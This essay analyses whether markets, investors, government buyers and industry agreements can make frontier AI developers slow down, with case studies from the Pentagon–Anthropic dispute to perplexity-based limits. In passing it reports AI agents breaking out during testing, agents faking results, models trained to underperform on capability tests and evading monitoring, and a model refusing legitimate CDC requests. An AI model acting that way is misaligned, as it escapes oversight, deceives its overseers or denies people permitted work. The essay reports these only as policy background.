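An investor's attitude to risk should depend on what else it owns. Suppose a release would raise a developer's value by 10%, but might cause a catastrophe that halved the value of every investment in the world. A founder whose whole fortune is in the developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below about 20%. A pension fund with 2% of its money in the developer gains only 0.2% from the release, so it loses on average if the chance is above 0.4%. These figures are invented and count only money, but they suggest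 that large, diversified funds have the strongest financial reasons to want caution. Those funds have almost no power over the companies in the table.

### Going public, or not

On 12 September 2026, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year. He said the company had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company, as Berkowitz reported. A private company does not have to publish quarterly results or watch its share price fall when it delays a model. It also doesn't have to disclose as much. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety was the main reason for OpenAI's decision.

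Anthropic went ahead with its public offering. Writing before the offering in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Dario Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI but objects that he was "not worried enough to delay going public".

The offering did force Anthropic to warn investors of those dangers, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a prospectus contains an important false statement, buyers can sue the company even if the mistake was honest, so a prospectus deserves more trust than an essay by a chief executive. But a company can hardly be sued over a risk it disclosed, which encourages it to list every danger without dwelling on any. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down how much it would pay for safety. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to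 help build better AI, and that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, criticised that plan in a statement published on 18 November, the day before trading began. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, and according to The Next Web the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. Amodei usually replies that Anthropic has given up revenue and part of its lead for safety, but this does not answer the charge, because Anthropic had just told investors that its business depended on winning the race to build self-improving AI.

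The statement had no visible effect on the sale. Anthropic and its selling shareholders raised nearly $120 billion, including the private sale. Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the statement. Some investors may also have paid less because of the company's public purpose, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested they might.

### What one morning's share price can show

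Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day it announced limits on its own speed, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) cites in *AI*. The rise does not necessarily mean that investors reward caution.

But the same figures imply that the shares had closed at about $91.50 before the announcement. They had been below $83 at one point in the previous week, so they had already gained more than 10% within days without any news of a delay. To isolate the effect of one announcement, economists subtract the movement of the whole market and compare the remainder with the share's usual daily swings. Anthropic's shares had been trading for less than two weeks, far too short a time to establish their usual swings.

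Even if the effect is real, it is hard to interpret. Amodei also proposed laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors, and investors may have liked those more than the delay. Others may have expected a six-week pause to make a costly security breach less likely. The rise is stronger evidence that investors don't punish every delay than that they want one.

### Votes and bonuses

Shareholders who want more caution can put a proposal to a vote at a company's annual meeting. In February 2024, 37.5% of the votes at Apple supported a request for a report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. That is a strong result for a proposal that management opposes, but Apple did not have to act on it, and companies can usually ignore even a proposal that wins.

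Electing new directors is more forceful. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 thought ExxonMobil was unprepared for a move away from oil. It owned about 0.02% of the company and persuaded the largest index funds to help it replace three directors. Each Exxon share carries one vote. At Anthropic the same campaign would fail even if every public shareholder backed it, because together they hold 49.9% of the votes. Investors don't seem to avoid companies with unequal votes either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the economist Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, shares in technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market.

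Boards can also tie executives' pay to safety, but a poorly chosen measure can reward them even after a disaster. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon, gave its executives safety bonuses for 2010, the year the rig exploded, because its rates of injuries and accidents had met the target. The company called it its best year for safety. After a public outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families. A bonus based on the number of reported AI incidents could also pay out in a year with a major accident, and it would reward managers for not reporting incidents.

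A bonus would also have to be large compared with what executives gain when the share price rises. Each of Anthropic's founders owns about 240 million shares. If a founder earned $10 million for meeting a safety target, a rise of just over four cents in the share price would be worth as much. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but a rise of 21 cents would add $10 million to the value of the shares each plans to keep.

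## Can buyers make safety pay?

A large customer can influence a developer without owning shares in it by making a precaution a condition of payment. The customer can add that condition to its next contract without waiting for a legislature, and can drop it just as quickly. But the condition binds only developers that want the contract, unlike a law, which applies whether or not they profit from the precaution.

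Such a condition is effective only if the contract is worth more to the seller than the precaution costs, which usually takes a large buyer. The buyer must also be able to check that the seller has complied. Finally, another supplier has to offer something close to what the buyer needs, and the buyer must be willing to switch if the seller refuses.

Few AI buyers are large enough to make safety pay on their own. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That is little more than a day's revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. Even if such agreements were pure profit, it would take five of them to cover the $1 billion cost of the delay in the earlier liability example. Private buyers also have little reason to pay extra for a developer's caution, because an AI catastrophe would hurt them whichever model they had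 bought. Governments have more reason to, because they are supposed to act for everyone who might be harmed.

### Green buildings in California

Some of the best evidence that public buying can shift a private market comes from construction. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) studied 735 Californian cities between 2001 and 2008. A few dozen had required their own new public buildings to meet a green standard, usually LEED, which awards points for features that reduce a building's environmental impact. The rules did not apply to private developers. The study compared these cities with others that had no such rule but were similar in size, population and environmental attitudes.

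Private developers registered more buildings for LEED certification in the cities with rules, and more local architects and builders qualified as LEED professionals. The same pattern appeared in neighbouring cities that had no rule of their own. This makes it less likely that a green-minded council caused both the rule and the private buildings, for instance by speeding up permits, because that council had no say over permits in neighbouring cities. The numbers were small, since the average city had fewer than two private registrations in the whole period.

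Simcoe and Toffel think the rules broke a deadlock in which developers were waiting for builders to learn the standard and builders were waiting for developers to want it. A city that promised to buy green buildings gave builders a reason to learn the standard without waiting. If the rules had mainly made people more aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, but the researchers found no sign of that.

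AI evaluation may be stuck in a similar way. Few groups can test a frontier model properly, partly because few customers demand such tests. A government that bought only independently tested models could give more people a reason to learn how to test them.

But the researchers warn against extending their result to markets where the government buys little or where the standard brings few direct benefits. Governments accounted for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, and landlords could charge 3 to 5% more rent for a LEED building. AI developers depend much less on government customers, and there is no comparable figure for what a safer model earns. LEED also measured performance poorly, because it mostly rewarded design features such as bicycle racks rather than measured energy use. The evidence that it cut running costs is mixed.

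### What cloud companies had to prove

The US government has already made security a condition of selling it cloud computing. Before 2011, each agency checked each cloud service for itself. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, replaced this with a shared process. A company documents how it meets a list of security controls (410 at the highest level), and an outside assessor checks that it meets them. Other agencies can then reuse the results.

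Meeting the requirement is worth more to sellers when an approval can be reused, because one approval can give them access to many customers. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the number of authorisations at large agencies rose by about 60% between July 2019 and April 2023. Companies and agencies told the GAO that they estimated the cost of a single authorisation at anywhere from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. Microsoft can easily absorb costs at the upper end, but they can keep a small company out of the market.

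Agencies did not always enforce the condition. In 2019, 15 of the 24 largest told the auditors that they sometimes used unauthorised services, and one was using 90. Cloud companies also normally choose and pay their own assessors, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

An authorisation can also end up showing only that the paperwork was done. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email, which federal agencies were using with FedRAMP's approval, and read the commerce secretary's messages. A government review board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and it recommended that FedRAMP periodically re-examine old authorisations. Agencies relied on Microsoft's software for their daily work, so their threat to leave was weak, and they kept using it. Still, the State Department had noticed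 the intrusion only because it paid extra for detailed activity logs, and under government pressure Microsoft agreed to give other customers many of the same types of log for free.

In 2025 FedRAMP began replacing some of its long written descriptions with automated checks, which should make it harder for a company to pass by writing good documents. The programme still covers only the security of a service. Claude received authorisation at the highest level in June 2025, but an agency could not learn from this whether Claude might help somebody make a weapon.

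### What governments ask of AI suppliers

The main US rules on buying AI come from the White House budget office. Two memos from April 2025 require civilian agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, to stop suppliers from training commercial models on government data without permission, and to test AI before using it for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. A third, from December 2025, implements an executive order against "woke AI" by requiring contracts for language models to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. These rules cover how a model performs for the agency that buys it, not whether its developer tested it for catastrophic risks or rushed its release.

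Similarly, neither the EU nor Britain has made a frontier safety test a general condition of its contracts. The EU offers public buyers voluntary contract clauses, updated in March 2025, that follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring. A developer's duties under the Act apply whether or not a government buys its models. British guidance suggests that public bodies ask bidders how they will use AI in the work.

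OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, published in June 2026, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate frontier models before release, and would tie federal contracts to safety evaluation. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Losing government customers might therefore be one of the few consequences of a bad evaluation.

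In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objects that this "procurement gate" depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet. For example, there is no agreed way to measure a model's progress towards improving itself, and the center would develop one with the companies it measures. An agency that required a passing grade now would have to accept whatever test was available, so the gate could repeat FedRAMP's problem with paperwork.

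### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The largest dispute so far between an AI developer and a customer was about removing limits on how the customer could use AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered.

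In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

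On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, and cut it off from the military's other suppliers. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its deal for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns but, Axios reported, critics quickly pointed out that its terms left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. The following week the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts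 for much of the government, proposed its own "any lawful" clause.

Hegseth's order gave the department far more leverage over Anthropic than its spending did. Congress had created the label to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems, and the law did not let him ban contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic. But contractors could not safely ignore him. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival's model. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, many times the value of the $200 million agreement.

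### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. On 27 August she struck down Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and one of the two labels. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The day after Hegseth signed the label, the official negotiating with Anthropic had written that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Other agencies were also working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity, which they would probably not have done if they had suspected the company of sabotage.

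The appeals court in Washington upheld the second label on 25 September, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority feared "overly constrained" models might shut down and make military operations fail. Anthropic cannot switch off a model it has delivered, but the model could still refuse a task because of how Anthropic trained it. At a hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

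On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant a rehearing, but the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. For now, the military can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban.

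By 10 September the military had shifted about 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the technology chief of Palantir, a major military software contractor, said that the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir had to make part of the switch itself, so he had a reason to call it a success.

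Hegseth reasonably argued that elected governments, not companies, should decide how soldiers use their tools. But he could have acted on that view by buying elsewhere. Lin emphasised that the department was free to do so, and Anthropic had offered to help with the move.

The dispute was about how a customer may use a model, not how carefully a developer tests it before release. Still, it shows that a buyer can punish restraint as well as reward it. An "any lawful use" clause is easy to check, rivals were ready to supply the military, and the Pentagon was willing to walk away. No safety requirement in AI purchasing has had all three advantages. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake. With several suppliers, the Pentagon will find it easier to insist on its terms next time, whether or not those terms make AI safer.

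Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast despite the punishment, and investors bought its shares in November knowing about the label. A smaller developer that depended on government work would have found it much harder to refuse.

### What businesses check before they buy

Businesses often start by sending an AI supplier a security questionnaire, which can include hundreds of questions about encryption, access to data and subcontractors. Many also want an auditor's report on the supplier's security. Both help a buyer protect its own information, but they reveal little about how dangerous the model could be to other people.

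A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers AI specifically. An outside auditor certifies that a company assesses the risks of its AI systems, assigns responsibility for them and keeps records. The certificate covers the company's management system rather than any particular model, and the company largely decides which risks are acceptable. Anthropic was certified in January 2025, but the standard did not require it to keep its promise to pause.

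Some insurers use AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. Besides privacy and reliability, it covers safeguards to keep agents from helping with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. But auditors test the agent that a business deploys, often long after the developer has released the model behind it.

| Requirement | What it mainly checks | Does it reach catastrophic risk? |
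|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Security of a cloud service | Hardly |
| US rules for civilian agencies | Performance, neutrality, use of data | Hardly |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI risks | Only as far as the company chooses |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards on a deployed agent | Partly, for misuse |
| OpenAI's proposed condition | Evaluation of severe risks | Yes, if good tests existed |

Contracts have the same bias. They commonly require a supplier to report a breach of the customer's own data within a fixed time, such as 72 hours. Few of OpenAI's customers would have had a contractual right to be told about the break-in at Hugging Face, because it did not involve their data.

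Buyers can win large concessions when a risk falls on them. In 2023, business customers worried that copyright owners might sue them over text or images a model had produced. Between September and December, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to defend such customers in court. No law required this, but each company had to match its competitors' offers. Customers have won nothing similar for catastrophic risk, because no single customer would bear most of the loss.

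Some safety problems also matter to buyers. A business that lets an agent into its systems needs it to respect limits and report its work honestly, so an agent that fakes results is a bad product as well as a warning sign. Demand for reliable agents probably pays for some research that also makes models easier to control. But buyers have little influence over models that developers use only internally, and OpenAI's agents broke out during the company's own testing.

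Other safeguards can put buyers off, because customers notice the requests a safeguard wrongly blocks but not the attacks it prevents. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the government's public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

### Does safety change which model people buy?

There is little direct evidence that buyers reward safety. In 2024 the investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 technology buyers at American companies. When asked why they had moved to a new model, 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. But Menlo invests in Anthropic, which markets itself on safety. The survey also combined security with safety, so a company worried about leaks would have given the same answer as one worried about biological weapons.

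The Pentagon's choice of replacements is less encouraging. Vincent quotes Michael as saying that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Michael did not mention how safely OpenAI or xAI had developed its models, although xAI had exempted a coding model from its own honesty rule the year before.

Consumers reacted differently, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. But the app is free to download and the dispute had brought Claude wide press coverage, so the surge does not show how many people would pay for a safer model. Those who downloaded it in protest were responding to concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are much easier to picture than a missing month of safety testing.

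## Can rival labs agree to slow down together?

If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would lose much, and nobody would have to pay them to be cautious. But once the others slow down, each company can gain even more by secretly continuing at full speed. An agreement therefore lasts only if its members would notice cheating soon enough to respond.

### How quickly must cheating come to light?

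AI developers choose whether to race with every new model, not just once as in the simple prisoner's dilemma, so a company that cheats now may lose its rivals' cooperation later. Suppose two developers agree to hold back. Each earns 3 per period if both hold back and 1 if both race. A company that secretly races while the other holds back earns 5 a period until the other finds out, and then both race permanently.

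Let *w* be the weight a company gives the next period compared with this one, so that a payoff of 1 next period is worth *w* today, and a payoff of 1 the period after is worth *w* times *w*. Holding back forever is then worth 3 ÷ (1 − *w*). If the other company needs *k* periods to notice, cheating is worth (5 − 4*w*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *w*). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when

*w*^*k* ≥ ½.

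| Periods before the rival notices | Lowest weight on the next period at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Even a fairly impatient company keeps the agreement if violations are detected after one period, but only a patient one does if detection takes four. The payoffs are the same in every row, so this difference in stability comes only from the speed of verification.

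The weight also depends on whether the company expects a next period. Some people at the leading developers think the first AI able to improve itself could settle the race. A company might normally give the next period a weight of 0.95. If it also sees a 20% chance each period that somebody wins for good and nothing afterwards counts, its real weight is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. It would then keep an agreement if cheating were detected after two periods, but not if detection took four. Agreements therefore get harder to keep as the danger they are meant to prevent gets closer.

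The game uses invented numbers and leaves out a lot. A company that would rather race than join a shared slowdown, like those Karnofsky worries about, has different payoffs, and detecting cheating faster would not persuade it to slow down. A company might also mistake a rival's honest progress for cheating and end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

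The best-known working example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees described its first years in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The utilities were motivated by the risk that a bad accident at any reactor could turn the public against all of them, which is what the title refers to.

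INPO regularly sends a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities to grade each plant. Outsiders do not see the grades, but once a year INPO's president showed them to a room full of chief executives, utility by utility, and Rees thought the embarrassment strongly motivated them. Utilities also have a financial incentive to earn good grades, because their mutual insurer requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers the grades when setting premiums.

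Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done little in response. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent Philadelphia Electric a devastating assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Rees called the commission a gorilla in the closet because INPO rarely had to mention it, but everyone knew it was there.

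Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the mid-1990s. The commission became stricter over the same years, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. Its inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's lid, although both INPO and the commission had inspected the plant many times.

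### What the chemical industry promised

American chemical manufacturers had a similar motive after a leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours. Every member had to sign up, but at first no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel those that failed to.

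Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the toxic emissions of more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and industry. Member companies were dirtier than others to begin with, and they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without sanctions, bad performers can join such a scheme for the good reputation it gives them.

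Later work is more encouraging. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable ones, but in a second study they estimated that Responsible Care had cut accidents at members' plants by about 70%. A likely reason is that a company pays for much of the damage from its own accidents, whereas its pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, an unenforced agreement can help companies do what is already in their interest, but does little to prevent harm to others.

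AI developers would probably keep a promise to protect their models from thieves, since each of them loses if its own model is stolen. A promise to slow down is more like a promise to pollute less, because each developer could gain by breaking it while the others keep it. The developers share some of the nuclear operators' motive, since a disaster at one could lead to strict rules for all of them. But unlike the nuclear operators, they compete directly with each other, and no American agency has the power to shut them down.

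### From Seoul to the White House

AI developers made their first wide agreement at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks within nine months. They also promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later. Each signatory set its own limits, nobody checked them, and by METR's count only twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025.

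President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

- Staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the model from breaking into other systems.
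- A separate internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- A committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go, and there is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks, who did not sign it, treated the matter as more or less settled.

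The accord is more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in its early years than like INPO, though it improves on the early program by having an outside evaluator. Its most useful clause may be a minor one, in which the companies agree to meet regularly and set common standards, because those meetings could lead to a limit on speed.

### Fourteen days

Amodei had proposed a slowdown two weeks before the accord. He wrote that calls in 2023 to pause AI had made little sense because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with China.

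His second essay, in November, gave the first specific figure, a 14-day wait at Anthropic. During that time, the company can release a new model or use it for other work, but not for research on making later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one.

Fourteen days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much each wait would delay AI progress. He used a model of how AI might speed up its own development, built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works. In that model, a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays the first by about two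 months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

Anthropic's other measure achieves less in the same model. A six-week delay in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve alignment and secure its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security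 problems. That is a real gain, but a company might keep this kind of promise without any agreement.

Critics think the 14-day wait is far too short. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it needs to stop. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the critical level of capability, in which case the six waits would total 12 weeks.

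Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a first small step, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Lifland, who would prefer a pause, still sees value in the practice. A company that has never kept a model away from its own researchers doesn't know how hard that is, and it would be better to find out now than when a law requires it.

### What should a shared limit measure?

On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits for the whole industry. Under their proposal, described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what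 models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that went past it.

They did suggest a measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it typically gives the right piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model that gives it a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called pretraining loss. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores since GPT-3.5, although competitors can see from them where the company stands.

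A limit on perplexity would have one clear advantage over the computing thresholds in current laws because it would count gains in efficiency. When a company finds a more efficient way to pretrain a model, the model's perplexity improves even if the company uses no more computing power.

But modern models get much of their skill after pretraining, through reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Someone who watched only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company splits text into pieces differently and longer pieces are harder to guess.

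Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss. The first is that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures for this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

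Kaplan's second drawback is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as you like. In the game above, a company with such a trick can race for as long as it wants before anyone notices.

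The third drawback is that the limit could make models more dangerous. It would restrict the safer stage of training and push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic trains models in thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some of the recent incidents.

Ivanov estimated how much a perplexity limit could slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. If the leading closed models behave the same way, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially if companies under a limit put everything into the later stages. Halving the speed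 might still be worthwhile, and he notes that it may even be about the right amount of slowing.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Evading monitoring is close to the concern behind Altman and Brockman's first limit, so the two companies seem to agree more on the danger than on the number. But these abilities are harder to measure than loss, and a company could train a model to do badly on tests of them.

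| Promise | Who checks it | What companies have done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments: publish a framework and stop at one's own limit | Nobody | Twelve companies published frameworks by the end of 2025 |
| White House accord: four layers of control and regular meetings | An outside evaluator at each company | Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted evaluators, OpenAI on narrower terms |
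| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No named outside checker | Anthropic adopted it on 30 November |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No named outside checker | Anthropic moved the start from November to January |
| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | Nobody yet | OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves |

METR's staff inside Anthropic could probably notice if the company broke its 14-day rule, which makes that promise easier to verify than most. But no evaluator can tell Anthropic within weeks that OpenAI has sped up, or tell OpenAI the same about Anthropic.

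### When a slowdown looks like a cartel

American companies that agree to slow down also face a legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the standard example is competitors agreeing to produce less. Managers can go to prison for violations, and injured customers can claim three times their losses. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

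Antitrust enforcers have good reasons to distrust such agreements, even those about safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce exhaust fumes. Under the alleged agreement, no company would gain an advantage by fitting the devices first, so none had to pay for them. The companies settled without admitting the charge. An outsider might find it hard to distinguish that agreement from one between AI labs to slow down, since in both cases rivals agree not to improve a product too quickly.

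Good intentions are not a defence either. A society of engineers once banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument, because Congress had to decide whether competition was too dangerous. A court might likewise refuse to consider safety arguments from AI developers who agreed to slow down together.

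The legal risk depends on what the companies do. They can usually share test methods and accident reports, as INPO's members do. Agreeing not to train a model above a certain size is much riskier. Pachocki's suggestion, as Kaplan describes it, falls in between, with each developer individually adopting a common limit. If each company really decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute. But judges can infer an agreement when competitors talk to each other and then do the same thing.

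Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have a bill that would address this obstacle by giving developers more legal room to cooperate on safety. The difficulty for any such law is writing an exemption too narrow for the largest developers to use safety meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers, but clear enough that their lawyers won't tell them not to rely on it.

The Defense Production Act offers an older model. Under the act, the government can sponsor agreements between competitors and protect participants from antitrust claims. Officials have to attend the meetings and keep records. In 2020 the government used the act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A legal limit on the speed of AI development would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other.

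### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Even a perfect agreement between American developers would leave out the companies trying to catch up with them. No Chinese developer signed the accord. Several of the best Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them. If the American companies slow down and the Chinese ones do not, the most capable AI might end up with developers who are less careful, under a government that Americans trust less.

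In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The American companies have stronger models they have not released, so their real lead may be longer.

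Developers can use a lead like this only once. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would use up about two months of it before AI research becomes fully automatic. A lead of three to seven months could cover that wait, though not comfortably, but it could not cover a slowdown of several years.

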